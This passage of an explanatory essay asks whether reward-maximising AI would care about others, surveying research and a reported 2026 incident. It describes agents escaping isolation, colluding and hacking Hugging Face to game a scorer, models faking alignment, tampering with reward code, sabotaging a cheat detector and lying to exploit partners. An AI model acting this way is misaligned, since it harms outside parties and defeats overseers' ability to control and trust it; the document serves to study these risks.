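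Developers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to break the rules, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes doubts that this would stop the agent from wanting such opportunities. He compares the agent to a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several failed escapes. If the guards were killed in a riot, the gate was open and a bus was waiting to take prisoners to a country that wouldn't extradite them, we would expect him to escape. He learned from the punishments which attempts fail, but he wants to be free as much as before.

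The prisoner wanted freedom before he met the guards, whereas a trained agent may acquire its desires during training. There is therefore some hope that it would learn to dislike rule-breaking itself, especially since "follow the rules" is a simpler motive than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that learning systems easily learn exceptions that increase reward. For example, an agent that plays Pac-Man can learn to avoid the ghosts except when they turn blue. The agent might learn the simpler motive if both motives earned the same reward in training, but whenever it breaks a rule unnoticed and gains from it, training reinforces the exception.

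This argument is about agents whose motives, unlike AIXI's, can be shaped by training, and it is not conclusive. Byrnes himself points out that reinforcement learning does not generally find the policy with the highest possible reward. An agent that never happened to lie successfully would get no reward for lying.

### What may make people different

Byrnes suggests that part of people's reward comes from inside them. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes a drive that he calls Approval Reward. We feel good when someone paying attention to us seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. We then come to feel the same way when we only imagine what our friends, or people we admire, would think. Byrnes thinks this may happen thousands of times a day. The drive makes people seek status and avoid blame, but it also lets them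 take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching.

Byrnes also uses the drive to explain long-term plans, in which people seem to accept something unpleasant now for a later benefit. He says that someone who saves for three months to buy a car usually feels proud of the plan straight away, perhaps because they tell their friends about it or imagine doing so.

If an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to want people to notice it following them, but not to take pride in following them. The reward from the button depends on what the engineer sees, whereas Approval Reward depends partly on one's own thoughts and plans. A person can feel ashamed while planning a lie that nobody will ever discover. If this shame subtracts 2 units per lie in the example above, lying on the ten safe occasions brings 10 − 20 = −10 units,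 so honesty is better.

AIXI cannot receive a reward of this kind. In its formula, an environment program takes only the agent's actions as input, so the rewards can't depend on the calculation behind an action. Every reward that AIXI could receive is therefore behaviorist by Byrnes's definition. He also says that, under common assumptions, Approval Reward can't be fitted into the theory of utility maximisers in a way that reproduces its effects in people.

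An embedded agent is part of the world, so its designers could let the reward depend on its internal states. But a pure reward maximiser will treat this like any other measurement, and try either to have whatever thoughts earn high reward or to disable whatever reads them. People sometimes do something similar when they talk themselves into believing that a selfish plan is fair.

Wanting approval is also different from caring about others. Someone who gives money to a beggar because their friends would admire it is not acting for the beggar's sake, and someone whose friends admire cruelty may take pride in being cruel. Byrnes describes a related drive, Sympathy Reward, that is closer to compassion. He attributes both drives to a circuit in the hypothalamus that can also produce spite, but its cell groups are so far hypothetical.

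Independent support for Byrnes's account is limited. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms began to spread in this way. This fits Byrnes's view that approval shapes what people do. But the paper defines a norm as just a regularity in behaviour, so its thesis doesn't show that approval makes people care about each other.

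Byrnes doesn't expect developers to find a similar reward by chance. Evolution could try different innate drives over a vast number of lifetimes, while programmers usually write one reward function by hand and cannot afford millions of large training runs to compare alternatives. Even a faithful copy of the human drives might not work in a system that does not grow up with a human body, at human speed, among humans. He thinks a solution probably exists, since most people are not ruthless, but he does not regard this as proof.

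### Could a system that starts from imitation stay humane?

Several readers of Byrnes's February essay objected that developers would start with language models, which learn to imitate human writing before they go through reinforcement learning. One reader suggested that this basis in imitation could lead such a system to become a consequentialist with human-like goals. People invent new things by pursuing outcomes, and their social instincts restrain them as they do so. A system that learned to imitate this whole process might acquire the restraint along with the ability to invent.

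Byrnes answers that the restraint would not last if the system kept learning without human input. To invent one new field after another, the system would have to keep changing itself. He claims that some kind of objective would have to determine which changes to keep, because otherwise errors would accumulate. As the system learned more from this objective, the influence of the human data would fade.

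If the system generates as much new training data in each period as there was human data at the start, only 1% of all the data will be human after 99 periods. Another reader, who is moderately optimistic about Byrnes's problem, proposed continuing the training for good character throughout. If developers reserved 5% of the data in each period for this, that data and the original human data would together always make up at least 5% of the total. Nobody knows whether 5% would be enough, because a small share of the data can have a large influence or almost none. The same reader pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of their existing values, which often strengthens those values. A system that judged its own changes in this way might preserve its character.

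In a different reply, a third reader expects developers to combine several rewards, some from equally capable AI systems that check for deception. This would resemble the pressure on our ancestors to convince each other that they were good allies. Byrnes objects that a ruthless agent can copy anything a kind one does. Someone who cared only about having many grandchildren could court, marry and raise a family as devotedly as anyone else whenever that was the best way to get them. So a reward for kind behaviour cannot favour a kind agent over a good enough imitator.

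The reader replied that pretending is hard to keep up. People are good at reading each other, someone who maintains two stories makes mistakes, and the best way to convince the members of a cult is to become a true believer. The reader also saw advantages that developers have over human friends, since they can record everything a system does, rerun a situation with small changes and inspect its internal workings. Byrnes thinks that lying is emotionally draining for most people but not intellectually difficult, since we easily tell a television character from the actor. He adds that if developers use what they find inside a system to train it, they also train it to hide its thoughts.

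The two disagree about whether the checkers' abilities will keep pace with the deceiver's. If they do, honesty may remain the easier way to earn reward. If they don't, Byrnes's argument becomes stronger. Neither has data that could settle this for superintelligence. Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if developers trained a system entirely by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with no imitation, and it turned out not to be ruthless.

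These replies describe ways in which training might produce a different kind of agent, whose goals come partly from human data or from the methods that worked during training. None of them would make a pure reward maximiser care about anyone. One reader noted that a planning agent chooses among imagined futures using an internal evaluation, which could in principle respond to learned concepts such as loyalty or keeping promises. The reader added that a long search may find plans that the agent rates as very loyal but that are not loyal at all.

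### Social skill and care

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton take a more optimistic view of reward in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They propose that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. An agent whose environment contains other agents gets more reward if it can understand, predict and influence them, so it should learn to do so.

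If this is correct, a powerful reward maximiser will have excellent social skills. Poland and Hutter's small agent learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player and to bully partners who gave way, without being taught to do either. But social skill in this sense is the ability to get what one wants from others, and an agent can have it without caring about them. Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that needs social intelligence to bluff about where it has hidden its nuts. They also argue that reward maximisation has an advantage over the usual equilibrium strategies of game theory because it can exploit other agents' mistakes.

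Their hypothesis is about abilities, and care isn't one. Still, reward might produce care indirectly in an agent with limited computing power. Working out whether each favour will benefit you takes time, and someone who likes their friends can skip the calculation and will rarely go badly wrong. Evolution may have made people fond of each other partly for this reason. Training might do the same to an artificial agent if fondness were the least computationally demanding way to behave well enough to earn the reward. AIXI has no use for such a shortcut, because its formula doesn't penalise computation.

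## What trained AI systems show

Developers already train AI systems with reward, but watching how those systems treat others could answer Hutter's question only if training with reward produces agents that want reward. It might instead produce agents that want whatever earned reward during training, in which case we would learn little about pure reward maximisers from their behaviour.

### Does training with reward create a desire for it?

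Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, thinks that training an AI system with reward generally does not make it a reward optimiser. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a reward-optimising cleaning robot would rather have its reward button pressed in a dirty room than clean the room without reward.

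His argument starts from what reward does during training. In the simplest version of the methods he discusses, the training program changes the network's parameters θ after each action *a* in a situation *s*:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives to the action, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The reward *R* only determines how far they move. The network does not need to receive *R* as an input or predict it. AIXI, by contrast, calculates its expected reward before every action.

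Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in the bin. The robot does this by recognising trash and grabbing it, so training strengthens recognising and grabbing. Later the robot may learn that the button changes it. It could press the button itself, but it has no reason to unless it already wants button presses. Turner adds that a robot that wants the trash put away has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press the button and leave the trash where it is.

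Turner argues that training can select agents for getting a lot of reward without making them care only about reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but did not produce animals that care only about that. He also points out that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, it will get the same reward whether it wants reward, the goal or red objects.

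The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something need not create a desire for it, but it does not show how often selection does create one. It may also be a poor guide to language models, because no animal could think of spreading its genes as a goal before people discovered genes, whereas a language model has read a great deal about reward before anyone rewards it. If the thought "this should get a high score" leads the model to a rewarded answer, training can strengthen the thought along with the answer. Turner himself describes this process in a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, and he says he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model.

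Turner later added that his essay concerns "model-free" methods, which adjust a network's behaviour without having it plan ahead. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the pseudonymous writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle how broad that range is. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which search for the moves with the best predicted result, seem closer to AIXI than Turner's robot does.

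Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and take control of its reward signal, unless its reward were something like a constant. But he denies that any real training process approaches AIXI as it improves.

### When training would favour reward-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat the desire for reward as one of several motives that training might strengthen. On their account, a motive gains influence over a system's behaviour if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. At least three kinds of system could earn the maximum reward in training:

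| What the system wants | Why it earns reward in training | What it might do later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or something close to it | It aims at reward directly | Continue to do whatever is rewarded |
| A distant goal, such as more paperclips in the long run | It needs to keep its influence to reach the goal | Seek lasting power |
| Many separate things, each in its own kind of task | Each earns reward where it applies | Depends entirely on the mixture |

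The motive that developers intend may earn less reward in training than any of these other motives. Suppose 5 in 100 programming tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code. A system that aims only to write correct code will pass the tests on 95 tasks, while one that aims to pass tests can pass them on all 100, so training favours the latter.

Whether reward-seeking also beats the mixture of separate motives depends mainly on how varied the training is. A system that has learned a separate motive for each of three kinds of task has no motive to guide it on a fourth, but a system that reasons about what would be rewarded can start getting reward at once. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL*, a 2026 toy model of this effect, adds that reasoning about reward may also help a system discover good strategies it would not otherwise have tried. If developers use only a handful of reward functions,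 the separate motives may be enough. Mallen and Shlegeris also think that many current models stay close to the human text they learned from, because they never try some of the tricks that training would have rewarded.

Even a system that seeks reward may differ from AIXI in how far ahead it looks. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test in which developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. They expect a reward-seeker to accept, even though it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away. AIXI would accept only if the offer exceeded all the later reward it stood to lose. If it expected 500 units of later reward after refusing and 100 after accepting, it would refuse any offer below 400. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly expects reward-seekers' desires to be shorter-term and less demanding than those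 of systems with distant goals. For this reason, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests satisfying such desires. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seeking apply equally to several similar motives.

A trained system's behaviour is hard to interpret. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that different motives can produce almost identical behaviour in training but radically different behaviour afterwards.

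### What a model learns when it learns to cheat

Trained models often earn reward in ways their developers did not intend, for instance by writing a program that prints the answers a test expects instead of computing them. This behaviour, called reward hacking, does not prove that a model wants reward, because a model that only wanted to pass tests would do the same. Tampering with the reward process would be better evidence, but so far models seem to do this rarely unless someone steers them towards it. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward code. The model did so in well under 1% of trials.

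For Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these cheats worked there. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about harmful ones, cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios, and sometimes sabotaged code for a tool meant to detect cheating.

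Ordinary safety training in conversations made the model behave well there, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Mallen and Shlegeris mention such a model as an example of how a motive can be active only in some contexts.

The model misbehaved less when the researchers prevented the cheating, made the safety training more varied, or told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. In the last case, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

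The effect of permission is the most informative result for Hutter's question, because cheating earned the same reward with and without it. Permission would matter to a pure reward maximiser only as evidence of what would be rewarded later, and earning reward in a forbidden way would not in itself give it a reason to become hostile to its developers. The model, however, apparently responded to what cheating means. In human writing, people who knowingly break the rules in one matter are often untrustworthy in others, and the model may have learned to act like such a person. The study therefore shows that training can produce deceptive and hostile behaviour, but the hostility seems to come from the human text rather than from a calculation that harm would increase reward.

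Some of the misbehaviour is consistent with maximising reward. Sabotaging a tool that detects cheating could help a model keep cheating, but telling itself that it has harmful goals has no obvious benefit. The study also gives little evidence of how often this would happen by accident, since the researchers supplied the cheats and picked tasks on which the cheats worked.

The remedies may not remove the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that common interventions can hide such misbehaviour, so that a model looks safe until something in its context triggers the behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes making a model safer by making it somewhat more like a reward maximiser. Developers would give the model a fairly harmless desire, such as one for high scores, before reinforcement learning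 starts. If the rewards turn out to be flawed, training may then strengthen this desire instead of a more dangerous one, and developers can later satisfy it.

### Reward training in social dilemmas

Researchers can also reward language models directly for their own payoffs in games like the prisoner's dilemma. Studies since the 1990s had found that small neural networks trained this way tend to learn to always defect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained on human text would do better. They replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with the letters A and B because the models had probably read about the original game.

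In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models at first earned more than constant defectors do, but training drove them towards constant defection. The same happened in two bargaining games. Training each model only on its own payoff therefore removed whatever cooperative habits it had learned from people. This supports Byrnes's doubt that restraint learned by imitation would last, at least when the reward directly favours greed.

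The second bargaining game, Trust-and-Split, shows how much the players lose. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 units each to one player and 1 unit each to the other. Each player has private information, and they can tell who values the coins more only by comparing what they know. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so one earns 50 units and the other 5, an average of 27.5. If they always give all the coins to the player who values them more, they average 50.

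Piche and colleagues compared agents trained on their own payoff with agents trained on the sum of both payoffs (a *w* of 1 in the reward). They also used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's moves influence what its partner will do.

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff with own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum with sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
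| Sum with own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The agents trained on the sum of the players' payoffs earned almost as much as possible when they played each other, but a selfish partner earned almost three times as much as they did. The agents trained only on their own payoff usually told each other honestly which cards they held, but then asked for all the coins.

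Advantage Alignment works by changing how strongly training reinforces each move. An agent's advantage *A* is how much better a move turned out for it than expected. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage, $A^1_t$ in round *t*. Advantage Alignment adds the partner's advantage, $A^2_t$, multiplied by a weight:

$$A^1_t + w_t A^2_t, \qquad w_t = \beta\gamma \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

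The number β sets the strength of the effect, and γ is the discount factor. The weight $w_t$ is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected and negative if it has done worse. For example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, $w_t$ is about 0.77 after two rounds in which the agent's advantage was 1. If the agent loses 1 unit by cooperating and its partner gains 3, the move counts as −1 + 2.3 = 1.3, so training strengthens it. If the agent's advantage was −1 in both rounds, the same move counts as −3.3, and training weakens it.

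The weight comes from an assumption that the partner prefers moves that are rewarding for the partner, not from a motive to help or harm it. This assumption gives the agent a selfish reason to make cooperation rewarding for its partner, although the agent looks like an altruist who turns hostile when treated badly. The result is close to tit for tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned 2.96 units per round with each other, compared with 1 when the researchers set β to zero.

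Piche and colleagues then trained new agents purely on their own payoff, against fixed partners. An agent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an overly trusting open model from OpenAI, another learned within about 50 training steps to exploit its partner, sometimes by claiming that a losing card was the winning one. Poland and Hutter's much simpler agent had also cooperated with reciprocators and bullied partners who gave way.

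Training on one's own payoff does not always lead to greed. It does when both players learn at the same time by a method that treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. AIXI's definition does not include this mistake. These experiments come closest to showing what a pure reward maximiser would do, because the agents' behaviour followed their payoffs so closely, and they suggest egoism that is friendly only to partners who can retaliate. The cooperative results are less secure because two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greed, all eight used models from one family, and three attempts with another model broke down into malformed text.

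### Do models become less cooperative before anyone rewards them?

Reward may not be the main reason finished models cooperate less. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) followed seven families of open models through three stages of development. The base model has only learned to continue text, the second version has also learned from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third has had further training on people's preferences or on rewards. Copies of each version played seven games with one another for 200 rounds, and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

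With 40 rounds visible, and with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, the models cooperated at these rates:

| Game | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying so that two others gain more | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Taking little from a shared resource | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Volunteering when one volunteer is enough | 81% | 52% | 46% |
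| Joining a project that needs several members | 87% | 81% | 85% |

The last game resembles Stag Hunt, since joining benefits a player if enough others join. The three versions hardly differ in this game, but the gap is large in games where cooperating leaves the player worse off whatever the others do. A longer memory also made the trained models less cooperative. Seeing 40 rounds instead of two lowered the average cooperation rate by about 8 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples and by about 11 after the last stage, but by only about 1 in the base models.

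Most of the change was present before any training on preferences or rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence that reward makes models selfish. The base models may not have been kind in the first place. In the first game, they paid about 54% of the time whether the others' gain was 2.4 times the cost or only 1.1 times, which is close to the 50% expected from a model that ignored the payoffs and chose at random. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to follow the instruction to earn a high payoff over the long run.

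Self-interest did not require them to stop paying. Let *R* be the others' total gain divided by the cost, and suppose that all three players stop paying for good as soon as anyone fails to. A player who keeps paying earns *R* − 1 per round, in units of the cost, and one who stops gets *R* once and then nothing. Paying is better as long as

$$\frac{R-1}{1-\gamma} \ge R, \quad\text{that is, as long as}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{1}{R}.$$

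The threshold is a 42% chance of another round for *R* = 2.4 and a 91% chance for *R* = 1.1, and the researchers told the models that the chance was 99%. The models may have failed to find an arrangement that would have benefited all of them, although mutual refusal is also an equilibrium.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did as well as the best of these strategies, and Singh describes them as nice, provocable and generous, the qualities that made tit for tat successful. They adapted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy mid-game. But tit for tat's success is famous, so the models may have learned to play this way from their training data.

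*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than other models in public goods games, where each player can contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. Models that sustained cooperation tended to reason about the group's good, while those that didn't tended to calculate their own advantage. This is what one would expect if better reasoning helps a model pursue whatever goal it already has. It does not show that the models' goal is reward, since a model can try to win a game without having any goal beyond it.

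### Agents that helped each other and harmed outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisation METR sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate how the agents had behaved and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a situation much closer to Hutter's society of agents than any laboratory game is.

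OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the activity came from an internal research model and the rest from the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, and they tried to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked.

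METR used AI systems to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or access credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
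| Restoring or replacing the program they were supposed to test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main reason. This resembles Cohen's prediction that an advanced agent will turn from its task to the process that evaluates it. But the agents were being tested, not trained, so passing would presumably not have brought them reward. They seem to have wanted the score itself, which is the kind of stand-in for reward we would expect from Turner's argument. They had found answers that would have passed, but mistakenly thought the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers and reject them. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

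The agents treated each other well. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR did not notice any that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results.

It is unclear how much altruism this took, because several of the volunteers thought they had almost no chance left. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.01 expected passes and gives the others 3, so it would volunteer with any *w* above 1/300. With a 50% chance of passing, it would need a *w* above 1/6. At least one agent with better prospects prepared such an experiment and then cancelled it because of the risk to its own task.

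AIXI would not volunteer even with a 1% chance, unless it expected something in return before the end of its life. The agents therefore behaved less selfishly towards each other than a pure reward maximiser would. Most of them were instances of the same model, so they may have reasoned like the embedded agents that cooperate with their copies, or identified with the group they called "the collective". A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in some situations. A researcher mentioned this to METR, but the investigation did not cover how the agents were trained.

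The agents showed outsiders no such consideration. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. In the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. However, Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the investigation, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and METR's classification does not include a wish to hurt anyone. The agents seem to have been indifferent to outsiders rather than hostile. Their behaviour is also a real case of the danger that similar AI systems may trust each other and act together against everyone else.

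The evidence has gaps. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they relied on AI systems that made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were describing. They did not check the classification of motives in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out its real motives, and an agent that has learned to speak of "peers" from human writing does not necessarily care about them as a person would. The investigators looked only at agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. But the incident was not unique. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users had not wanted, such as fabricating results or escaping from a test.
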